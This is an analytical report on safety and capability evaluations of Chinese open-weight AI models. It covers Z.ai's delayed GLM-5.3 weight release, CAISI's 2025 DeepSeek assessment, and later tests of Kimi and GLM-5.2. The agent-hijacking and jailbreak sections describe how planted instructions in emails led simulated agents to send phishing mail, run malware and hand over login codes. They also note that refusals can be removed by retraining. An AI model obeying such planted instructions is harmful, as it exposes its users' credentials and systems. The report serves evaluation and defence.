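Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks, because the model had become too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release without further tests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before (The Standard, *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*).

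Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 much more training on practical tasks. It deliberately included security exercises, but wrote in the model card that the cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai listed for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. These were Z.ai's own measurements, and nobody had verified them independently at launch.

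The delay applied to the weights, not the whole model. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, according to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代* reported that Z.ai opened its API to other developers on 19 August. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* says only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments, but this probably refers to the most sensitive cyber functions, which Z.ai reserved for verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

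Even so, the two weeks had some value. While the weights were on its own servers, Z.ai could still change them for everyone and watch how subscribers used the model. Z.ai said it aimed to limit the model's usefulness for attacks as far as possible while preserving its usefulness for defence. Security partners also got a head start on attackers who would need the weights, similar to the one the American executive order is intended to give its trusted partners.

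#### Who tested it

Z.ai did not name its launch partners when it announced the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Z.ai ran the two-week evaluation with vetted security partners but doesn't identify them either. When the weights came out, Z.ai's Li Zixuan said only that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

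In related work since GLM-5.2, Z.ai had been searching real software for flaws with more than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, and began submitting them to China's national vulnerability databases, according to 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, published by the business outlet Yicai. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) also lists Nankai University and the security firms Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak among the teams.

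These teams are the most likely to have taken part in the two-week evaluation, but the reports don't say that they did. The reports also describe a different kind of work, in which the teams used Z.ai's models to look for weaknesses in other people's software. That shows what the models can do, but not how easily someone could misuse them or remove their safeguards.

Neither list includes a government testing institute. Tsinghua and Nankai are public universities. The national databases received the flaws the teams found, but that does not mean they received the model. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* reproduces Z.ai's partnership form, which invites organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to apply. A state body could fit that description, and Z.ai may have had reasons not to disclose such a partner. On the published evidence, however, Z.ai ran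 this evaluation itself, with private firms and academics.

#### What came of it

Z.ai has not published what the evaluation found or what it changed. The model card shows the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores as the launch announcement two weeks earlier. Either Z.ai did not repeat these tests after strengthening the safeguards, or the changes did not affect the scores. The card therefore gives no evidence that the company reduced the model's usefulness to attackers.

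Z.ai described safeguards that included systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on the company's servers, so downloaded copies lack them. The training comes with the weights, but Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Anthropic, a competitor with a commercial interest in closed models, later tested the released version and found that its refusals could be weakened with little loss of ordinary ability.

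The GLM-5.3 licence adds little protection. IT之家 reports that it requires a security review only from organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service. A criminal group running the model on its own computers would be well below that threshold and would presumably ignore the licence anyway.

Z.ai justifies releasing the weights by arguing that defenders need them. If only a few American companies control the best tools for finding flaws, volunteer open-source maintainers and small security teams have to do without. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good example that supports this argument. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack while keeping sensitive data on its own systems. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026)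 recounts this and describes Z.ai's offer of free security audits and model credits for open-source projects.

This is a serious argument, and it explains why Z.ai chose a short delay over permanent restrictions like Anthropic's. But whether defenders gain more than attackers depends partly on how quickly people repair the flaws they find, and two weeks is not long to repair the more than 1,000 flaws of medium or high severity already found. A longer delay would have given maintainers more time, but it would also have put Z.ai at some disadvantage in a market where competitors release new models almost weekly.

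### Foreign testers and the talks with Washington

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has announced an agreement with a Chinese developer. Unannounced access is possible, but it would be a considerable risk for a Chinese company. Giving an unreleased model to CAISI, which also assesses "adversary" AI for the US government, would reveal the model's weaknesses to a rival state and could get the company into trouble at home. UK AISI might be a somewhat easier partner, although it works closely with CAISI, and the two evaluated Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

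The US and Chinese governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, according to Concordia AI, which described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic. After President Trump met President Xi in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, but it would not by itself let either side test the other's models before release.

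*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, makes more specific proposals about testing. It recommends that models that could cause widespread harm that is hard to reverse be tested for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. It also recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the results. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The contributors included CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai. The report does not represent the position of any government or company, so it commits none of them to such tests, but it suggests that a proposal for comparable testing before release would find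 some support among Chinese experts and at several of the larger companies.

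## The September 2025 US evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had attracted worldwide attention in January. The full report is 69 pages long (Mireles, 2025, *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek*). DeepSeek has no announced agreement with CAISI, but CAISI could test its models because the company publishes their weights. The models were worse than the best American models at some skills and much easier to turn to harmful uses. The security results are fairly sound, but they support much less than the commerce secretary claimed.

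### A political mandate and a late start

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's announcement of the evaluation, CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, the state of international competition and "malign foreign influence". This is why the evaluation covered prices and download counts as well as security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described the evaluation as the government's first of its kind.

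DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, 253 days before the report appeared. The report came 125 days after R1-0528, an update released on 28 May, and 40 days after V3.1, released on 21 August. Testers outside government had evaluated R1 sooner. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, published *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) on 5 March, 44 days after R1's release. CAISI had no instruction to publish such evaluations until July, which probably explains more of the delay than any technical difficulty does.

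DeepSeek released updated versions during those 40 days, and CryptoRank pointed out that the report left them out. One of these, the experimental V3.2, had come out the day before the report was published.

### The models and how CAISI ran them

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and political content.

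*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the models ran from downloaded weights on local machines. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. The other three American models are closed, so CAISI must have accessed them through the companies. Because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, the company could not see the questions, but the models were also tested without the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service.

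All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers with CAISI agreements at the time. CAISI did not include xAI's Grok 4 or any models from Google or Meta, though these were already on the market. This is a serious limitation, because including a few of them could have shown whether the security gap was between American and Chinese developers or between companies that spend heavily on safeguards and companies that don't.

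### Software, cyber and science

SWE-bench Verified, a typical software benchmark, gives a model a real fault reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and checks whether the model's repair passes the project's automated tests. In Cybench, a cyber benchmark, the model must break into practice systems and find hidden text. For tasks like these, the tester connects the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again.

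A model's score depends partly on the quality of its scaffold and how much text it may produce. METR adjusts its scaffolds to give a model the best chance of succeeding, and limits time and text. CAISI set token budgets for the models it tested (a token is a word or part of a word) and defined them in an appendix to the DeepSeek report. NIST referred readers of a later evaluation to that appendix.

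The best American model beat DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In its announcement, NIST did not specify whether this was a difference in percentage points or a relative difference, but the gap on Cybench was larger than 20% by either measure. DeepSeek scored 40% and the American side 74%, according to Ticong. The two sides were nearly level in science and general knowledge, the Israeli security news site iHLS reported.

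The phrase "the best U.S. model" is also ambiguous. If CAISI picked the highest American score separately for each benchmark but used V3.1 throughout for DeepSeek, the American side had the advantage of drawing on several models. GPT-5 or Opus 4 alone might still have beaten V3.1 on most tests, but by a smaller average margin.

DeepSeek was also improving quickly. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, V3.1 scored 66% on SWE-bench Verified in the launch results, up from 45% for R1-0528 less than three months earlier. These scores and CAISI's may come from different scaffolds, so they shouldn't be compared directly, but DeepSeek's gain suggests that a measured gap between two developers can go out of date within a few months.

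### One cost comparison

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one comparison, in which GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level on the 13 performance benchmarks. iHLS reported that CAISI matched the two models by performance rather than size, which is reasonable because buyers care about the cost of getting a task done. That cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If one model's tokens cost half as much as another's but it needs three times as many, it is 50% more expensive to use.

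The pairing doesn't justify the general claim, though, because it doesn't cover the cost of the larger models, GPT-5 and Opus 4. An open-weight model also has no single price, because anyone can host it. Hosts charge different rates, and a company that runs the model on its own computers pays for hardware and electricity instead.

Eric Hartford, who makes open models with the refusals removed, wrote the most detailed attack on the report, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He complained that CAISI gave no method for its cost figure. That goes too far, since NIST stated the basis of the comparison and the report defines the token budgets. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026, and this time the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek.

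### Agent hijacking

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email account or a web browser, to carry out a task for its user. To do this, it has to read material from strangers, where an attacker can hide instructions. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as one stream of words and has to determine which instructions to follow. If it follows the attacker's, the attacker has hijacked the agent.

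CAISI developed its tests for this with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings in which people might use an agent: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. As NIST explains, each test is a hijacking scenario in which the agent gets an ordinary task from its user and comes across planted instructions while doing it. For example, the user might ask for a summary of the day's emails, one of which tells the agent to forward a login code to an outside address. The tester counts how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

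Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those based on American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over login credentials. DeepSeek agents gave away two-factor login codes in 37% of attempts, compared with 4% for the American ones, according to Ticong. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

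The ratio of 12 is less reliable than these percentages, because a small change in a very low rate can change the ratio a lot. If the American rate for login codes had been 3% instead of 4%, the ratio for that attack would have risen from about nine to about 12. The difference is large either way, and a failure rate above a third is a concern for anyone who gives a DeepSeek-based agent access to email or passwords.

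The low rates for American models are less reassuring than they look. Staff at CAISI and elsewhere in NIST have since written that a fixed set of attacks goes out of date because attackers find new ones, and a model that resists last year's attacks may be vulnerable to this year's. AgentDojo is also public, so developers can train their models against it. Some of the American advantage could therefore come from familiarity with this kind of test.

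### Jailbreaks

To measure how easily people can jailbreak a model, a tester starts with requests that any model should refuse. The tester rewrites each request with a jailbreaking technique, sends it to the model, and judges whether the model complied. A Just Security policy article that draws on CAISI's safeguard findings mentions requests for help with hijacking webcams and running romance-investment frauds.

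When a common jailbreaking technique was used, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The 94% figure falls just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, so the figures probably come from different parts of the report, but both sets show DeepSeek responding to far more of these requests than the American models.

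The networking company Cisco had already reported a similar result for DeepSeek. Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests in seven categories. According to SecurityWeek, all 50 attacks worked on DeepSeek's model, while 26% worked on OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% worked on the other models. A 96% rate is 48 of 50 attacks, so at least one other developer's model was about as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's. A tester who compared DeepSeek's model with that one would have found almost no gap.

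#### Bare weights against a protected service

If CAISI tested GPT-5 and Opus 4 with their developers' filters running, its average scores for those models reflect two safeguards, the filters and the training, whereas its scores for DeepSeek reflect only the training. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper had already shown that filters made a difference to R1.

Whether this was unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to misuse DeepSeek's model can download it without the filters, while someone who wants to misuse GPT-5 has to get past OpenAI's. The comparison is therefore a sound measure of what each attacker faces, but a poor measure of how carefully each company trained its model. It also doesn't describe the experience of people who use DeepSeek's own app.

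The like-for-like comparison would be with gpt-oss, another open model. Hartford wrote that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models and asked where Meta's Llama and France's Mistral were. CAISI's list does include gpt-oss, so he is wrong that it left out other open models entirely, but one model from one company is a small sample. He also claimed that gpt-oss is extremely easy to jailbreak. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% includes gpt-oss, that was not true of the technique CAISI used, although other techniques may work better. NIST's 2025 announcement gives only averages for the American models, whereas its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026) separates open-weight from closed American models in the hijacking results.

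The jailbreak rate of an open-weight model matters little to determined criminals, because they can retrain either gpt-oss or R1. It matters more to businesses that build a product on the weights and don't want their customers to misuse it. Hartford advises these businesses to test any model and put a separate filter in front of it. That is good advice, and it implies that CAISI's result is useful.

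Compliance also doesn't show competence, since a model that agrees to help with an attack may give bad instructions. METR had tried to measure ability directly, using two suites of tasks to test whether R1 could take dangerous actions on its own. CAISI's cyber benchmarks similarly measure how well the models can hack. But NIST's announcement reports no results on biological or chemical weapons, which are among CAISI's main concerns and may be the most serious safety question about an open-weight model.

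### Party narratives

CAISI also asked the models 190 politically sensitive questions in English and Chinese, iHLS reported. It checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models did. The State and Commerce Departments had already been scoring Chinese models with a standard set of questions in both languages, according to Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*.

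A fourfold ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. In a later evaluation with more questions, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when answering in Chinese, according to NIST (2025). NIST warned that scores from the two question sets are not directly comparable, but the later figure suggests that the model followed the party line in a substantial minority of cases rather than most.

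Hartford objected that a model trained on Chinese data and subject to Chinese law will naturally reflect Chinese views, and that nobody tested the American models for American bias. The first objection explains the result but doesn't refute it, and CAISI counted inaccurate claims rather than any Chinese point of view. The second objection is stronger. CAISI tested for Chinese state narratives because the AI Action Plan called for this, but a test for only one government's narratives can't show which models are more neutral. It also lets an agency of a rival government decide what is inaccurate.

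Using downloaded weights helped this part of the evaluation. DeepSeek's servers played no role, so any censorship CAISI saw must have come from the model's training. According to MEXC, the report describes the filtering as built directly into the models. A company that hosts the model in the United States will therefore get much the same answers unless it retrains the model.

### Downloads

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the starting point was low. MEXC reports that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models grew by 135% over the same period. Despite this slower growth, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to The Decoder.

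NIST also wrote that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in adoption. DeepSeek could have lagged while growing fast, but download counts can't establish the lag, because nobody can download GPT-5 or Opus 4. Among downloadable models, Chinese developers were slightly ahead, with 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers.

According to the announcement, R1 drove the adoption of Chinese models generally. R1 surely helped, but download figures alone can't separate its effect from that of Alibaba's Qwen releases. If the aim was to warn Americans about the Chinese models they were most likely to be using, Qwen would have been at least as good a choice for the first evaluation.

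### "Adversary AI"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said that American AI "dominates", that DeepSeek trailed far behind, and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. Some press coverage attributed his language to the report. For instance, the South China Morning Post wrote in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

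The report was more cautious. According to MeriTalk, it said that its results were preliminary and that it did not endorse any model. Daily Security Review noted that the researchers limited their findings to the areas they had tested.

Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "far behind" fits the Cybench result and the security tests, but not the results in science and general knowledge. His warning about foreign AI goes beyond what CAISI examined, since it tested only one foreign company and no French, Canadian or Korean models.

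CAISI's mandate already called China an "adversary", a political description that the tests could neither confirm nor refute. Weak safeguards are not a sign of hostile intent, since an agent that obeys planted instructions will obey them from anyone, including an attacker whose target is in China. Hartford attributes the weakness to low spending on safety training, and Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged its safety mechanisms. Both explanations are guesses, but more plausible than sabotage. The narrative test comes closest to supporting Lutnick, because Chinese law requires developers to keep their models' political answers within official limits.

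Hartford mainly complains that the government blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running the weights locally, which doesn't. He is right that these are different risks and that the government's report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Just Security, which argues for restricting Chinese models, also concedes that people can inspect open weights and run them entirely on American hardware.

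But running the model at home and checking that no data leaves the machine, as Hartford proposes, doesn't address the hijacking result. A model that only chats can't send anything. Once its owner connects it to an email account, a stranger's message can make it send out passwords. CAISI found this problem in the weights themselves, so local hosting doesn't remove it.

His objection to private benchmarks has some merit, because outsiders can't repeat those tests. CAISI keeps some tests private because developers may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their scores. Since DeepSeek trailed on almost every benchmark, public ones included, the private tests can't explain the overall result. Hartford also wanted a comparison with early American models such as GPT-3, but that would have been little help to someone choosing a model in 2025.

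The political reading travelled quickly. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood connected the findings with a proposed ban on DeepSeek on government devices.

### What the weights could not reveal

CAISI had each complete model but almost no information about how DeepSeek made it. The company has published a general description of its training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek wrote that it trained the base version of V3 on plain web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It said it did not intentionally include such material in the final phase of that training.

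OpenAI disputes this kind of account. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Yusuf Mahmood described the memo in written testimony to the committee and added that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies. Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute. Two models may give similar answers because one learned from the other or because both learned from the same web pages, and DeepSeek has the records that would show which happened.

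CAISI also could not rule out a hidden backdoor. A backdoored model might behave normally until it received a particular phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase would be unlikely to try it. The absence of evidence in the report therefore supports DeepSeek less than Hartford thinks, although it is no reason to suspect a backdoor either.

The tests also gave CAISI no direct information about the models DeepSeek was still developing, and without an agreement it could only wait for the next release. DeepSeek might have used the hijacking results to improve V3.1's training if it had received them before publishing the model.

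It is unclear whether DeepSeek responded to the evaluation, or whether CAISI sent it the results before publication. The *Nature* paper appeared about two weeks before the evaluation, so it was not a reply. The paper also does not show how much of its safety testing DeepSeek did before releasing R1 in January, or whether any result would have led it to withhold the model.

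## Later government tests of Chinese open-weight models

After the DeepSeek report, CAISI published tests of four more Chinese models between December 2025 and July 2026. It tested the last of these, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with UK AISI. Neither institute has an announced agreement with any of the developers, and for most of the work they didn't need one, because they could download the weights. The Kimi K3 results came out before the weights did. That test covered only hacking, and neither institute appears to have published a test of a Chinese model since.

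| Model | Released | Results published | Access | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Open weights, presumably downloaded | Most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest advance on DeepSeek V3.1; heavily censored in Chinese |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Weights, run on CAISI's cloud servers | Weaker on CAISI's tests than on those DeepSeek reported; usually cheaper than a comparable American model |
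| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Weights, run on CAISI's cloud servers | Never refused to develop working attacks as an agent; resisted every public hijacking attack |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Not disclosed; weights not yet public | Completed a 32-step simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts; reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models |

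CAISI reported faster over these months. It took 40 days to report on DeepSeek V3.1, 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, 31 days for GLM-5.2 and a week for Kimi K3. The GLM-5.2 figure includes nine days after testing ended, because CAISI (2026) completed the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July.

### How the institutes got the models

CAISI downloaded the weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It did not use services run by the developers or other hosting companies, so none of these companies could treat CAISI differently from other users.

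A tester who runs a model without the developer's help can easily set it up badly and get scores that are too low. CAISI used the settings that developers publicly recommend and checked its setup by reproducing some of their published results. For GLM-5.2, it chose a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to offer its own customers the same one. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A cooperating developer's engineers would normally provide such advice, but here the public documentation was good enough.

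CAISI published less about its setup for Kimi K2 Thinking than for DeepSeek, but it referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods, so it probably downloaded Kimi's weights too.

Kimi K3 was different because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says only that the model's "hosting setup" limited the institutes to a selective set of tests. It does not name the host or mention any help from Moonshot. TechInformed reports that Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its API, so the institutes most likely tested it as ordinary customers of either Moonshot or another company hosting the model.

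Moonshot may have given the institutes special access without anyone announcing it. The limited testing is some evidence against this, because the institutes could have run their usual tests on an early copy of the weights. Customer access would also explain their caution, since the host could have kept any private test questions they sent.

### Scores on tests the developer didn't choose

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking by largely repeating the DeepSeek evaluation with the new model added, so the results are easy to compare. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of Cybench, the same as V3.1, and 56% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55% for V3.1 and 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4. The gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and V3.1 was larger on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, where they scored 51% and 37%. On one mathematics test, Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat all the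 American models in the comparison.

CAISI changed its approach for V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, two of which the model was unlikely to have seen in training. One was PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in a different programming language. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that the organisation behind it shows to only a few outsiders. DeepSeek's published scores put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but in CAISI's testing it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

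The pattern is clear when V4 Pro is compared with Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions, public) | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs, public) | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, public) | 46% | 32% | 14 points |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
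| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 63% | 46% | 17 points |

One explanation is that V4 Pro's training data included public questions or close copies of them. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. CAISI estimated that score from only some of the tasks. DeepSeek had not reported results for these challenges, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2. Developers tend to publish the scores that make their models look good, and that alone could explain much of the difference.

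CAISI could have been selective too. It committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. This does not guarantee a balanced list, but it is more than most developers do. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has its own political agenda and pointed to an independent index showing a steadier gap between the two countries. However, CAISI also published cost results that favoured DeepSeek, which would be odd if it wanted to make DeepSeek look bad.

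Those results came from a better method than the single comparison in the 2025 report. CAISI first excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token than V4 Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared what each model cost on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

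Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 also looked weaker on PortBench, a private test. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60% and about the same as V4 Pro.

Long tasks, rather than private questions, may explain part of this weakness. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that the model was technically skilled at short hacking tasks. In longer attack scenarios, it often got through the first stages but never completed a full scenario. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which Irregular put in a similar range overall, did better on these longer scenarios.

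### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it didn't

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in two ways. It first sent the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the answers it did give often contained less useful detail than before.

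CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which the model works as an agent. It receives a version of the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, along with information about a flaw, and has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 never refused. The tasks stated no harmful purpose, and a security researcher might do the same work to get the flaw fixed. Z.ai had apparently trained the model to react to openly criminal wording, which a competent attacker can leave out.

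Some American models did stop during these tasks. CAISI had left their developers' filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would on a user's own computer. CAISI hadn't explained this choice in its 2025 announcement. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models with the filters off.

The GLM-5.2 assessment also included biology, which was missing from the DeepSeek announcement. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much it wrote, not whether the answers were right. The result therefore doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 would be useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

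#### Hijacking

GLM-5.2 resisted planted instructions far better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI had replaced the public AgentDojo tests with its own private simulation, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice cases, then used the most effective one for each situation on new cases. None of the selected attacks worked on GLM-5.2.

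Real attackers can also write new attacks, so CAISI used an automated system that keeps adjusting its attack to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist the attacks for more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task delivered in one way, and CAISI worded its conclusion cautiously.

Nine months after Lutnick warned about "adversary AI", another Chinese developer had an open-weight model that resisted all the standard attacks. This makes it less likely that DeepSeek's weakness was related to where the company was based.

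### Kimi K3

The institutes ran only two tests on Kimi K3, both on hacking. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The best American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 made progress towards many attacks but completed none of the 41 at the highest level, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The American models completed an average of 20 at that level.

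The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for the gap. That would make sense if American models refuse to produce the most dangerous attacks, since there would be no such answers to copy. But only Moonshot knows how much of its training data came from other models.

The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best models had done so in six and seven of ten attempts.

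Which number matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who can make many attempts may need only one success, while someone who risks setting off an alarm each time will care about the average. One success in ten is also a rough measurement, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Their simulation had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for actions likely to trigger alerts, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-run company.

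The American models again ran without their filters, and this time the institutes did not name the models. The scores compare the models' capabilities, but an ordinary customer of an American company would also face the filters. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone choosing a tool for a crime, the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

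Scores for the same model can also differ between reports. CAISI's earlier assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the report two weeks later gave it 24%. The institutes did not explain the change, which may come from a different setup or a new run. The difference is small compared with the gap with the American models, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

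### Testing before the weights come out

The Kimi K3 report appeared seven days after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. During those four days, anyone could read a government assessment of a model that Moonshot could still change or withhold. The government didn't need an agreement with Moonshot to test the model this early, because Moonshot was already selling access to it.

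UK AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 later than it did. Earlier in July, it announced in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026) that it would test the model after the weights came out, in the same way it had just tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Those tests included 70 short hacking tasks as well as the simulated network. The joint report on Kimi K3 was quicker but much less thorough, and its estimate of the model's overall hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone.

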